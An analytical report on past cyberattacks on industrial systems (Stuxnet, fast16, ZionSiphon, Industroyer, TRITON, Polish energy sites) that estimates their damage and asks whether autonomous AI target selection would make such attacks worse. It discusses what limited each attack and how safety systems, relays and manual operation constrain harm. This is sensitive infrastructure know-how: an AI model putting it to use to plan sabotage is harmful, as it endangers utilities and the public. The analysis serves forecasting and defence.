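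The 2011 update by Albright and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion. It estimated that Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. Natanz held about 9,000, and routine breakage and Stuxnet had each used up about 1,000 more. That would have left enough for between 1,000 and 4,000 replacements, far too few to rebuild the plant. The slow attack was more damaging, measured by delay, if Langner is right about the stocks, but a sudden one would have been worse for Iran on every measure if Albright and colleagues are right. Which attack would do more damage depended on Iran's stores and suppliers, which software inside the plant's controls could not observe.

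Lindsay explains the restraint differently. In Lindsay and Kello's *A Cyber Disagreement*, an exchange of letters published in 2014, he argues that the planners feared detection, and that stealth "bounded the ambitions of the attack". Under either explanation, the damage was limited by what the attackers wanted or feared, not by a poor choice of target, so better target selection would have added little.

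### Years and money

Stuxnet's makers paid heavily for their knowledge of the target. Lindsay cites a report that the Bush administration authorised $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet itself may have cost more or less than this, because the sum may have covered other projects and left out the staff and infrastructure that the intelligence agencies already had. The attackers also needed machines to practise on. Schneier's *More Stuxnet News* summarises a New York Times report that Israel had tested the malware at its Dimona nuclear site on centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's.

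*More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) reports Langner's estimate that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. An attacker who did not mind discovery could have skipped much of that work, with or without AI. Autonomous target selection might have reduced the reconnaissance needed, but it would not have replaced the tests on real centrifuges, which showed whether the sabotage worked once the malware had found its target.

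Lindsay (2013), in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, concludes from this history that attacks on industrial systems are harder than people assume, and that they add slightly to the power of states that are already strong. Aanonsen describes a related argument by the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer that covert cyber operations must trade speed, intensity and control against one another. Stuxnet fits this pattern, since its makers had tight control but needed years of preparation and did limited damage. Autonomous target selection could ease the trade-off by shortening the preparation, or it could just give attackers more speed and less control.

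Jason Healey, whose reply Aanonsen also summarises, objects that cyber operations can hit many systems at once and that their effects add up. He thinks the record looks mild partly because states have been unwilling to take bigger risks. If so, the 1,000 centrifuges Stuxnet damaged are a poor guide to the most damage a less cautious attacker could do.

### fast16

A second piece of sabotage software from the same period, fast16, came to light only in 2026. Its developers compiled it in August 2005, according to a timestamp in the code. Zetter reports evidence that the United States, Israel or another ally made it.

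The fast16 malware falsified the results of computer simulations so that engineers working on a nuclear weapon would think their designs were failing. It never touched machinery, so strictly it was not a cyber-physical attack. SecurityWeek reported that the security company SentinelOne could name only candidates for the affected programs when it published its analysis. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) confirmed two of them and the malware's purpose. Both programs also have everyday uses, such as modelling car crashes, but Zetter reports that fast16 acted only when a program was simulating a high-explosive detonation with one of three mathematical models. As with Stuxnet, people had chosen the target and the software checked for it.

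The purpose of fast16 is much better established than its effect. Albright, whom Zetter interviewed, thinks it could have wasted the engineers' time and lowered their morale, but doubts that the false figures ever reached real equipment. He thinks Iran was the likely target but does not rule out North Korea or Syria. It is not clear whether the victims ever found the software, and nobody has measured a delay.

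The case does show that a stored check can need updating. Symantec's researchers noticed that the developers had added support for different versions of the simulation software out of sequence. They suspect that engineers switched versions when the results looked wrong, and that the attackers learned of each switch and followed. If so, the attackers kept updating the malware's description of its target long after they had chosen it, and needed fresh intelligence to do so. Malware that could recognise the target after such a change would have saved them that work and perhaps kept the attack going for longer, but it would not necessarily have done more harm on any one day.

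fast16 also matters for how an analyst reads the list of known incidents. Somebody uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a public service for scanning suspicious files, in October 2017, and nobody noticed it there for two years. The SentinelOne researcher who then found it spent years failing to decipher it, until he and a colleague used AI for the job. Malware that acts on very few machines gives few people a reason to look for it. Stuxnet came to light because it spread and made computers crash. Known incidents therefore probably under-represent attacks with narrow target selection, and the missing ones could be great successes or complete failures.

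### ZionSiphon

A sample of ZionSiphon first appeared on 29 June 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Detect ZionSiphon Malware* (2026). That was five days after the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran ended. The security company Darktrace described the malware in April 2026. Its makers wanted to change chlorine levels and pressure at Israeli water plants, and SecurityWeek's *ZionSiphon Malware Targets ICS in Water Facilities* reports that the code contains a message about poisoning the population.

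Because of an error in its targeting check, the malware rejected its intended target and deleted itself. This was lucky for the public, since a faulty check can also accept a plant the attacker did not mean to hit.

ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israel's water supply, had a faulty check for selecting targets. Darktrace believed that a working version could have done real damage, according to Help Net Security. But Jimmy Wylie, a malware analyst at Dragos, argues in CyberScoop's article *Dragos* that ZionSiphon would have been harmless to water plants even with a correct check, because the rest of it was full of errors and false assumptions.

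Wylie's view has more support, since Help Net Security also describes the malware's sabotage functions as largely unfinished. Even Darktrace's Nathaniel Jones, quoted in SecureWorld's *ZionSiphon*, thought the malware was either a development build or the work of an immature group, though he also took it as a sign that such malware no longer comes only from well-funded states. Dragos counts fewer than ten publicly known pieces of malware that can threaten industrial control systems, and doesn't include ZionSiphon. Even with perfect target selection, ZionSiphon's expected damage would have been zero or close to it.

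The check had another fault. It was supposed to confirm that a computer belonged to a desalination plant by looking for the names of certain programs and folders, but Wylie judged those names to be "fictional and likely LLM generated guesses", meaning that a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had probably made them up. The developers seem to have asked AI for the process knowledge they lacked, and either could not or did not compare its plausible but invented answer with a real plant.

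It is uncertain how far this applies to attackers now. Wylie inferred the use of AI from the code, and any model the developers used dates from June 2025 or earlier. Newer models may describe a desalination plant more accurately, but developers without access to a plant would still have trouble telling whether the description was correct.

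## Industroyer and the attacks on power grids

Stuxnet, fast16 and ZionSiphon carried target descriptions written by people, whereas Industroyer, the malware that blacked out part of Kyiv in December 2016, searched the network for equipment to act on. A year earlier, attackers had cut off power elsewhere in Ukraine by operating the controls themselves. Security analysts call the group behind both attacks Sandworm, and in 2020 US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over them. Because the same group attacked the same country's grid both manually and with partly automated target discovery, this pair is the closest real attacks come to an experiment on autonomy. The evidence is weak, though, because there was only one attack of each kind and figures for the damage conflict.

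### By hand in 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity company saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open circuit breakers, the switches that connect parts of a grid. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) states that more than 50 substations and about 225,000 customers lost power across three regional distribution companies. These companies run the lower-voltage lines that supply homes and businesses.

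In *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (2017), Whitehead, Owens and colleagues found no evidence of automation and say that the cursors moved as if a person were holding the mouse. The breakers opened within minutes of one another, at substations run from at least 17 local control centres, so several people were probably working at once. Malware on the companies' networks helped the attackers get in and delayed repairs, but it could not have caused the outages, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre.

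The attackers spent months preparing and then opened the breakers in about an hour. Idaho National Laboratory thinks they probably got in through emails sent from May 2014, about 19 months before the blackout. Whitehead and colleagues date the first emails to March 2015, and a Ukrainian deputy minister said the attackers had been collecting information for at least six months. SANS and E-ISAC judged that the attackers' greatest strength was this long reconnaissance, more than their tools or technical expertise. Software that only sped up the last hour would have shortened the operation very little.

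The attackers entered the networks of six distribution companies and blacked out three. Nobody has established why they chose these companies, or whether they tried to cause outages at the other three, so the case provides little evidence of how well people select sites.

The companies restored power within six hours by sending technicians to operate the substations by hand. The attackers had also ruined communication equipment in the substations and wiped computers, and more than two months later the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely. The grid itself was unharmed. Whether the attack caused lasting damage therefore depends on whether an analyst counts control equipment or only the loss of supply.

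### With software in 2016

At 23:53 on 17 December 2016, a substation north of Kyiv lost power. It belonged to Ukrenergo, which runs Ukraine's high-voltage grid. Ukrenergo reported a loss of 144.9 megawatts (MW) for one distribution company and 58 MW for another, according to UNIAN's *Serious power failure reported in Kyiv region over weekend, reasons named*, a total of 202.9 MW. *Industroyer*, a database entry from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), puts this at a fifth of Kyiv's consumption at that hour.

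Ukrenergo's engineers switched to manual control. They began restoring the supply after 30 minutes and finished within 75, the head of the company said in Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016). The 75 minutes ran from the start of the blackout, not the start of the repair, since C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017) reports that power was back by 1:05 a.m., 72 minutes after the failure.

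Industroyer automated finding the devices on the network and sending them commands, both of which people had done in 2015. Joe Slowik, an analyst at Dragos, wrote in *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) that no earlier malware had affected a grid "semi-autonomously", though he found the direct effects unimpressive given what the malware could have done.

People still did most of the work in the 2016 attack. They chose the utility, broke into its network and decided when to strike. *Industroyer Crashoverride* (Lipovsky, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2017) also describes people staging the malware by hand. The software identified equipment it could command, but it did not work out which breaker mattered most, as an engineer would. The attack is therefore evidence about automated discovery, which is only one part of target selection.

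Discovery could still help an attacker. Idaho National Laboratory's *Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020), a training exercise that begins by comparing the two real attacks, suggests that such malware frees attackers from maintaining hidden access, may shorten their preparation, and can be adapted for other utilities that use similar communications. It does not measure how long the 2016 attackers prepared. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017) also warned that the malware was built for reuse in other countries, but nobody has publicly reported an attack elsewhere that used it.

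### Which blackout was larger?

The estimate of energy not delivered in 2016 depends on how quickly the load is assumed to have come back. All 202.9 MW was off for the first half hour, so at least 202.9 × 0.5 = 101 megawatt-hours (MWh) was not delivered. If all of it had stayed off for the full 75 minutes, the total would be 202.9 × 1.25 = 254 MWh. If the load returned steadily between 30 and 75 minutes, the total would be about 180 MWh.

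The 2015 figures are less consistent. Whitehead and colleagues give a loss of more than 130 MW, and most accounts say that customers were without power for one to six hours, which implies a loss of roughly 130 to 780 MWh. But Ukraine's energy ministry put the loss at no more than 73 MWh, about 0.015% of the country's consumption that day. At 130 MW, that is an average outage of only 34 minutes, which contradicts the usual account. Perhaps the companies did not lose the whole 130 MW at the same time, or the ministry counted only part of the outage. Idaho National Laboratory's own figures also differ, with six hours in its 2022 report and less than four in the 2020 exercise.

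| | 2015, by hand | 2016, with Industroyer |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | More than 50 distribution substations | One transmission substation |
| Load lost | Over 130 MW | 203 MW |
| Customers | About 225,000 | Fewer than in 2015 |
| Longest outage | Up to 6 hours | About 75 minutes |
| Energy not delivered | 73 to 780 MWh | 101 to 254 MWh |
| Customer-hours lost | At least 385,000 | Less than 282,000 |

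The ranges for the energy withheld by the two attacks overlap, so it is unknown which attack withheld more. If power returned steadily in 2016, as the 180 MWh figure assumes, the partly automated attack withheld between a quarter and two and a half times as much energy as the manual one.

The comparison is clearer in customer-hours. On that measure, the manual attack of 2015 probably did more harm to the public, unless the ministry's low figure is correct and most customers got their power back much sooner than they remember. SANS and E-ISAC report that one of the three companies, which at first announced 80,000 affected customers, had substations disconnected for three hours. That is 240,000 customer-hours, and the other 145,000 customers would bring the total to at least 385,000 if each lost at least an hour. No customer count is available for 2016, but Idaho National Laboratory says fewer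 were affected than in 2015. Fewer than 225,000 people without power for at most 75 minutes is at most about 281,000 customer-hours.

Both blackouts were small on a national scale. SANS and E-ISAC rated the 2015 attack's effect on the power system as low, but said the companies themselves would probably have called it critical.

### Why the comparison says little about automation

The 2016 attack cut more load than the 2015 attack mainly because it hit a transmission substation, which feeds many smaller ones. The 2015 attackers cut 130 MW across about 53 substations, or roughly 2.5 MW each, while the 2016 attackers cut 203 MW at one. People chose that site, so the roughly 80-fold rise in load lost per substation does not show that the attackers' adoption of automated discovery increased the damage.

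The attacks also came at different times, the first on a Wednesday afternoon and the second just before midnight on a Saturday, so the amount of demand that could be lost was different. Ukraine's grid companies had also had a year to learn from the first attack, and Ukrenergo's engineers suspected early on that they were facing another one. That may have shortened the second blackout, regardless of what the software did.

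A fair test would have two teams with the same aim attack the same substation many times, one with automated discovery and one without, which is possible only in a simulation or a laboratory. The two Ukrainian attacks do rule out the claim that automating part of an attack on a grid reliably makes it much more damaging. If automated discovery had multiplied the harm by ten, the increase should have been visible in the customer-hours of lost power, even with all the other differences between the attacks.

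### What the 2016 attackers wanted

Slowik argued in a 2019 Dragos paper that the attackers did not get what they wanted, contrary to what we have assumed in the comparison so far. Besides opening breakers, they tried and failed to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment when a fault threatens to damage it. Slowik concluded that the blackout was only a first step and that the attackers meant to cause physical damage at the station. SecurityWeek reports that he also thinks they hoped for wider outages.

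If Slowik is right, the attack could have done much more damage had one part of it worked. In 2017, Dragos judged that the worst case for this malware was outages lasting hours or a few days, not weeks. If the 203 MW had stayed off for three days, the loss would have been 203 MW × 72 hours, or about 14,600 MWh, nearly 60 times the maximum for the actual blackout. This is a rough upper limit, because engineers would have rerouted some of the supply.

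Slowik inferred the attackers' aim from their tools and the order in which they used them. The attackers may have included the relay tool because they had it, or to see what it would do. Even if it had worked, it might not have caused destruction, since the engineers might have noticed that the relays were not responding. Expert estimates of the malware's purpose changed between 2017 and 2019 without any new attack, so a forecaster should treat both the earlier and later estimates as uncertain.

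The failure also bears on whether autonomous selection would have helped, because the attackers had already chosen the station and the relays but made mistakes in the execution. Software better at writing and testing code might have made the attack far more severe without selecting any targets. Researchers who compared the 2016 attack with a successful AI-assisted one would credit the whole increase in damage to "autonomy" unless they recorded separately who chose the targets and how well the attack tools worked.

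If an attacker limited the damage on purpose, as Stuxnet's makers appear to have done, more capable software will add little damage until the attacker wants to cause more. If an attacker intended more damage but made a mistake, better tools could increase the damage even if the attacker's intentions stay the same.

### The attacks of 2022

In April 2022, six weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's emergency response team and the Slovak security company ESET stopped an attack on high-voltage substations. The attack used a new version of Industroyer, which ESET named Industroyer2, and was scheduled for the evening of 8 April. Ukrainian officials said it would have cut off power to about two million people, but this estimate can't be verified because the attack was stopped.

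Industroyer2 was less automated than the original. Its makers wrote a detailed list of the equipment into the program, so they had to rebuild it for each new victim. The group behind both versions, the most experienced attackers of power grids on record, had tried automated discovery once and then went back to a stored list. ESET did not establish why. The group may have already known the network well enough, or it may have wanted the reliability that Cary and Cebul attribute to fully scripted attacks.

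The second attack of the year succeeded on 10 October 2022, when intruders sent commands through a Ukrainian utility's control software and cut power at a substation. The security company Mandiant investigated and published its findings in November 2023, but did not give the number of people affected or the length of the outage. On the day of the attack, Russia also began a series of mass missile strikes on Ukraine's power system, including on the city where the utility was located.

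The attackers may have timed the blackout to coincide with the strikes, but the evidence is only suggestive. Mandiant thinks they may have had the capability ready as much as three weeks earlier, which suggests that they were waiting. If they had picked a day at random from those three weeks, the chance of hitting the first day of the strikes would have been one in 21, or about 5%. That figure overstates the case for a plan, because a blackout on the day of a major battle or a national holiday would have seemed just as striking, so the chance of some notable coincidence was higher than 5%. Moscow also presented the strikes as retaliation for the explosion on the Crimean bridge two days before, which would have left little time for coordination unless the order to prepare the strikes came earlier or the hackers were already standing by.

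The timing seems somewhat more likely to have been planned than coincidental, though Mandiant did not claim to have proved it. If it was planned, the attacker, human or machine, must have had access to the military plan and known the date of the operation. Software inside the substation's controls could read voltages and breaker positions, but not a missile schedule.

The outage caused by the cyberattack probably added little to the day's damage. Missiles destroyed equipment across the country, and nobody can separate out the cyberattack's share of the damage without a published figure for it. For a forecaster, October 2022 clearly counts as a case of a cyberattack causing an outage, but it provides almost no information about severity.

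### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy. The attackers ruined controllers that let grid companies monitor and command the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity.

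The destruction within individual substations appears to have been partly automated. The attackers damaged devices in the numerical order of their network addresses, and when an attempt failed, they did not continue to the next address in that part of the network. This order is unrelated to how a wind farm works and resembles the baseline of an attacker who hits whatever is within reach. It shows that an attack can be automated without any target selection.

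Poland's grid stayed stable for several reasons. The farms kept generating power after the attackers cut their communications. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but that losing all 30 farms would not have threatened the stability of the national system at the time. Polish grid companies also typically require each farm to connect to them through a simple serial link, which makes it harder to reach their own networks from a farm. At the large heat and power plant, security software detected and blocked the data-wiping malware.

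Better selection of components could therefore have raised the damage from no lost generation to the loss of 30 farms' output, but it could not have caused a national blackout from those sites. Grid simulations can be used to study whether attacking a different set of sites could have caused one.

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed another attack from the same campaign, on a smaller plant that supplies heat to 50,000 residents. The attack shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system, but the operators reacted quickly, the outage was short, and the heating never stopped. The investigation took more than three months, and the attackers had used a route that CERT Polska had never seen in a real attack. A count of the campaign's effects based only on the first report would have included no interruption to any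 physical process.

The conversion rate for this campaign depends heavily on what counts as a physical effect. The attackers reached industrial equipment at at least 31 sites (the 30 farms and the smaller plant). At all 30 farms they broke control equipment that had to be repaired or replaced. If ruined controllers count as a lasting physical effect, conversion was close to 100%. It was only about 3% if the attack had to interrupt a physical process, even briefly, because that happened at one site in 31. Neither figure includes the large plant, where the malware targeted data.

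Who carried out the Polish attack is disputed. CERT Polska blames a group linked to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, while Dragos and ESET see signs of Sandworm, according to Rescana's *CERT Polska Report*. If it was Sandworm, the group has moved over ten years from opening breakers by hand to destroying controllers in bulk, with less effect on the public. If it was a different group, with its own skills and aims, the five attacks should not be read as one group's progress.

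### Speed, intensity and control

In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer (2021) uses the Ukrainian attacks to explain why cyber operations achieve less than people expect. He argues that the speed of an operation, the intensity of its effects and the attacker's control over them are negatively correlated, so an attacker who gains on one tends to lose on the others. His evidence, which he summarises in Modern War Institute's *The myth of cyberwar and the realities of subversion*, includes five major disruptive operations by Russia in Ukraine.

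The argument starts from the fact that an attacker uses the victim's own systems. Maschmeyer explains in Lawfare that the access must stay hidden at least until the effect occurs, because a victim who discovers it can revoke passwords and remove the malware. Working quickly leaves less time to learn the system and raises the risk of a mistake. More intense effects require deeper access, which takes longer and is easier to notice. They also require the attacker to predict how an unfamiliar system will behave, and a wrong prediction means losing control. A Lawfare review of his later book adds that attackers can often have two of speed, intensity and control, and that they frequently give up speed.

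*Goodbye Cyberwar*, by Maschmeyer and Myriam Dunn Cavelty, concludes that cyber operations are too slow, too weak or too volatile to be useful as weapons in war. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid fits this conclusion well. The attackers took up to 19 months, kept good control and disrupted the power supply for a few hours. Idaho National Laboratory notes that they did not do excessive damage to the grid or its control systems. In 2016, the attackers aimed for a more intense effect, if Slowik is right, and lost control of the part of the attack that mattered. The attackers in Poland reached many sites but had little effect on the electricity supply.

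The theory is weak as a forecasting tool because a slow attack, a weak one and one that goes out of control would all confirm it after the fact. To test it, an analyst would have to score speed, intensity and control for each operation before knowing how the others scored, and include the operations that victims stopped early. The published cases also come largely from one country's attacks on another, in which the attacker knew the Soviet-era equipment unusually well. Healey (2022) objects that Maschmeyer's verdict of "limited utility" ignores factors such as the ability to hit many systems at once.

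If automated target selection loosens the trade-off, it should do so mainly by making attacks faster, since attackers spend much of their time finding equipment and learning what it does. Software that did this work in days would remove the constraint that Maschmeyer's reviewer singles out. There is little evidence that this has happened so far. Industroyer automated only the search for devices, inside a network that its operators had already broken into. The faster attack of October 2022, which Mandiant thinks took the intruders only a few months, relied on software that the utility already had and involved no autonomous selection.

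The effect of autonomous target selection on the attacker's control is harder to predict. An attacker who lets software choose targets gives up some control. If the software misreads the plant, it may hit something the attacker wanted to leave alone, with nobody there to stop it. But software that monitored the results of its own actions could correct mistakes that a fixed program could not, and it might have caught a mistake like the failed relay attack of 2016. Neither the Ukrainian nor the Polish record shows whether the loss of control or the ability to correct mistakes has the larger effect.

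Automation may make an attack harder to hide, because control networks usually carry light, regular traffic and software exploring them stands out. An agent that could learn a plant in two days would gain nothing from that speed if it set off an alarm on the first. Much depends on whether defenders are watching for attacks. The 2015 victims apparently had no continuous monitoring of their control networks, while security software at the large Polish plant blocked the attack.

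Automation could increase the damage even if the trade-off remains. A negative correlation means that an attacker who wants more speed must accept less of something else, but it doesn't fix how much of each is available. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team needs 18 months to prepare a six-hour blackout, and that new software cuts this to six months with the same chance of success. The team would still have to choose between a quick, weak attack and a slow, strong one, but it could carry out three such blackouts in the time one used to take. Expected damage per year would triple without any single blackout getting worse. To detect such a change, an analyst would have to track how long attackers spend inside networks before they act, and published estimates for the 2015 attack alone range from six to 19 months.

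## TRITON and the limits on damage inside a plant

In 2017, attackers spent months inside the network of a Saudi refinery and petrochemical complex and reached its safety system. Their malware, which investigators called TRITON, could have disabled that system. Instead, an error made the safety system shut the plant down, and nobody reported lasting damage. The attackers had picked a dangerous target but failed to carry out the attack, so the case helps to separate the value of target selection from that of execution.

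### Two shutdowns at Petro Rabigh

The complex, Petro Rabigh, covers 3,000 acres on the Red Sea coast and makes more than five million tons of petrochemicals a year. Its safety system used controllers from the French company Schneider Electric. E&E News, an energy news service that investigated the attack in 2019, compares them to a household circuit breaker because they stop the process without human approval.

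Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) places the attackers in the company's office network by May 2017. A Schneider Electric manager quoted in Control Global's *Anatomy of a cyber-attack and successful recovery* (2018) thought the intrusion might have begun much earlier, about two years before the attack. On 2 June, the malware accidentally tripped one safety controller, and the refinery stopped for seven days. Schneider Electric's engineers attributed the trip to a mechanical fault, the plant restarted, and the attackers had another two months to work. On the evening of 4 August, six controllers tripped. Engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. The stoppage lasted ten days, and this time investigators found the malware.

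The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment of a programmer at a Russian defence ministry research institute. The indictment alleges that the conspirators designed TRITON to disable the safety system while the plant appeared to run normally, so that they could damage the refinery and injure people nearby. The same manager at Schneider Electric had said in 2018 that the attackers' intent was still unknown.

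The published estimate of lost revenue, $938,000, looks too low. E&E News gives the company's sales as more than $9 billion a year, or about $25 million a day, so $938,000 is less than an hour's sales. A partial shutdown may explain some of the gap. Idaho National Laboratory describes a complete shutdown, but E&E News says that part of the complex went offline. Even if only a tenth of it had stopped for ten days, lost sales would have been about $25 million. The company may have sold from stock, or the estimate may count only some of the loss.

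The costs of ordinary breakdowns at the same complex provide a second check. The energy newsletter MEES reported the cost of a power and steam failure in 2013, and *Saudi Arabia's Petro Rabigh forced to shut ops at petchem complex* (Suratman, 2014) reported the cost of a fault in an air supply unit a year later.

| Stoppage | What broke | Duration | Company's or analysts' estimate of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
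| 2013, loss of power and steam | Furnaces | 16 days of repairs | $67 million in repairs and lost profit |
| 2014, air supply fault | One unit, for less than a day | Up to six weeks to full running | $8 million of net income |
| August 2017, TRITON | Nothing | 10 days | $938,000 of revenue |

The three figures measure different things, but the accidents suggest that the TRITON stoppage cost millions of dollars, not hundreds of thousands. The 2013 accident also shows what modest physical damage costs at a plant of this size. Repairing the furnaces took only six days longer than the 2017 stoppage, but the bill was about 70 times the published figure for TRITON.

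### Would a better target have changed the result?

The target was already well chosen for the harm an attack could do. Julian Gutmanis, the contractor who led the first investigation, described the worst case as a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide and explosions. E&E News compares this with the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. Inside the plant, the attackers had reached the controllers meant to keep a fault from becoming a disaster, but they never got as far as choosing when to cause damage. Sources told E&E News that the attackers had apparently not meant to trip the controllers in August and wanted to keep their access until the right time came.

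Better target-selection software could therefore have added little to the damage. It might have picked a good moment to attack, but only if the malware had stayed hidden until then.

One objection is that the safety system was a poor target because it was likely to detect interference. If a component's failure would be catastrophic, engineers have often designed it to stop the plant when anything looks wrong. Attacking the safety system raised the possible severity of the damage but lowered the chance of success, and nobody can say which effect was larger. But leaving it alone would not have avoided the problem, because it would then have been working normally when the attackers tried to do harm.

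Sources also explain the attack's failure differently. Cary and Cebul blame incorrectly written malware and think that without the error the attackers could have caused physical damage. Schneider Electric's Andrew Kling, quoted in Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, says the controller detected a mismatch and responded as it should. Both can be true, but they lead to different forecasts. A more careful attacker or better software would avoid a coding mistake next time, but if the controller's design stopped the attack, the next attacker will run into the same check.

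The history slightly favours the second reading. After the first trip in June, the attackers had two months in the network, tested their tools several times and still tripped the plant again. But they may not have known they had caused the June shutdown, in which case they had no reason to look for the error. Schneider Electric also had a commercial interest in praising its own product.

Cary and Cebul forecast in 2020 that machine learning would reduce failed attacks by advanced groups because they could model the industrial process and rehearse on the model. A model of the refinery's temperatures and pressures would not have revealed a fault in code meant for a safety controller. AI has become better at writing and testing code since 2020, which is more relevant to this kind of failure, but the attackers would still have needed a matching controller to test on.

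The malware was also hard to reuse. According to E&E News, its makers tailored it to the exact model and software version at Petro Rabigh. Cary and Cebul count 18,000 other locations with the same safety device, but note that the malware would need changes to work at any of them. The indictment alleges that in 2018 the conspirators researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to break into the computers of the company that owned them. They did not get far enough for target selection inside a plant to matter.

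TRITON's failure is weak evidence about how often such attacks succeed, because it is a single case, and a method that worked 95% of the time would still fail on its first use one time in 20. The June and August shutdowns count as one failure because they involved the same malware at the same plant. A forecaster also should not count the case as 15 deaths that almost happened, because disabling a safety system harms nobody by itself. The attackers would also have had to push the process into a dangerous state, which investigators believed they had the access to do, and any remaining protection would have had to fail.

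### Safety systems

The safety system mainly limits conversion. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety system stops 99% of dangerous commands and a mechanical device stops 90% of the rest. One dangerous command in 1,000 then does damage. If an attacker disables the safety system without anyone noticing, one in ten does. Conversion rises a hundredfold, although the attacker is sending the same commands to the same equipment.

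This multiplication works only if the layers fail independently. If one intrusion can reach both the ordinary controls and the safety logic, as it might in the newer plants that combine them, the 99% no longer holds. An analyst comparing plants should therefore check whether the safety system is separate from the ordinary controls before asking how good the attacker's software is.

A capable attacker can plausibly shift this limit, since the TRITON group got most of the way. Software that adapts by trial and error would have more difficulty than its results in simulation suggest, because it can fail thousands of times on a simulated plant without consequences. At Petro Rabigh, the attackers' first mistake stopped the refinery for a week and the second brought in investigators. Practice elsewhere helps only as far as it carries over to the real controller.

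Safety systems also make disruption easier. A false alarm is enough to stop the process, because the equipment must stop whenever there is doubt about safety. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) describes a student in Taiwan who sent a false alarm over a railway's radio system and triggered emergency braking, which stopped four high-speed trains for 48 minutes. The braking worked as designed, which made the disruption easy to cause but also kept its severity low.

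The same overview describes a failed attack on a Swedish thermal power plant in spring 2025. Sweden's minister for civil defence credited the plant's built-in security protection. That phrase could refer to a safety system or to network defences. The difference matters for an estimate because network defences lower the chance that an attacker gains control access, while a safety system lowers the chance that an attacker with that access causes damage.

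### Mechanical protection

Relief valves, overflow pipes and similar devices limit how severe an attack can be, because commands cannot reach them. Cary and Cebul add that attackers need a daunting amount of intelligence about the plant even to avoid setting off these devices.

Each device covers only the hazard its designers had in mind. A relief valve protects a vessel from bursting but may do nothing for a pump connected to it. An attacker cannot change the pressure limit the valve sets, but could cause harm the valve was never meant to prevent. Owners also install less of this protection where they expect less danger. Kaspersky ICS CERT describes an attack in Køge, Denmark, that ruptured a main pipeline, so any protection there did not prevent the break.

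Mechanical protection prevents an adaptive attacker from causing the worst outcomes but not the smaller ones. Analysts estimating software's effect on damage should look for more broken machines, which fall in the middle of the severity range, before they look for more explosions.

### Operators, spare parts and repair time

Operators reduce severity by shortening the interruption. If they step in early enough, they can also prevent lasting damage, which lowers conversion. When ransomware disabled a control server at the water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota, staff ran the plant by hand for about 16 hours until they installed a replacement. The city said the water system stayed safe and in operation throughout.

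Operators can respond well without knowing that they are under attack. Staff at the smaller Polish heat plant kept the heating on during the December 2025 attack, though they first blamed an error by maintenance contractors, according to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Follow up Report 2025*. At Petro Rabigh, the same kind of misjudgment in June gave the attackers two more months. Restarting quickly limits the immediate damage but may leave the intruder in place.

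Manual work rarely replaces a whole process. In June 2026, a ransomware attack stopped the mills of the Australian sugar producer Mackay Sugar. Two days after disclosing it, the company was using manual control to crush cane at one mill, but only cane that growers had harvested before the attack. The rest of production had to wait for the computers that organise deliveries, and all three mills were running again 16 days after the disclosure.

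An adaptive attacker could weaken this limit by hiding a problem or by locking operators out of their controls. Software might do both faster than a person could, and might react to the operators' attempts at repair. It could not stop a technician from turning a valve by hand, provided that the plant still has a hand-operated valve and someone there who knows which one to turn. Cutting the night shift therefore increases the potential damage from an attack, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

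Spare parts and repair time also limit severity, because they determine how long destroyed equipment stays out of use. Software inside one plant can do little about either, since the spare parts inventory and suppliers' orders are not on the control network. Attack software could prolong outages by damaging similar equipment at many sites within a short time, so that owners compete for the same parts and technicians. For damage at a single site, an analyst can estimate severity better by asking the owner how long a replacement takes to arrive and install than by studying the attacker.

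### The Israeli food plant

In May 2026, refrigeration engineers went to a food producer in Israel whose cold rooms and freezers were warming up. They expected a mechanical failure but found that an intruder had tampered with the controllers, according to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*. Profero, the security company that handled the response, blames Cyber Isnaad Front, a persona it says the Iranian state directs.

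The plant had two refrigeration systems. The intruder interfered less with the older one, and the engineers restored it the same night. On the newer system, the intruder destroyed three compressors and locked the staff out of the central controller. The engineers had to trace the wiring and reprogram the controller from scratch. According to Help Net Security, the replacement compressors did not match the originals, so the engineers also had to rework the rest of the system, and the whole job took most of a week. Neither account gives the financial loss or the amount of food that spoiled.

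The mechanical protection at this plant worked but did not save the compressors. The relief valves opened and released the refrigerant, which may well have prevented worse damage, such as a burst vessel. A missing spare part lengthened the repair.

The intruder at the food plant did more lasting damage than the TRITON group, which broke nothing. But the refinery was stopped for 17 days, against less than seven at the food plant, and almost certainly lost more money because of its size. The food plant is the more relevant case for an analyst of conversion, while the refinery shows how severe the damage might have been.

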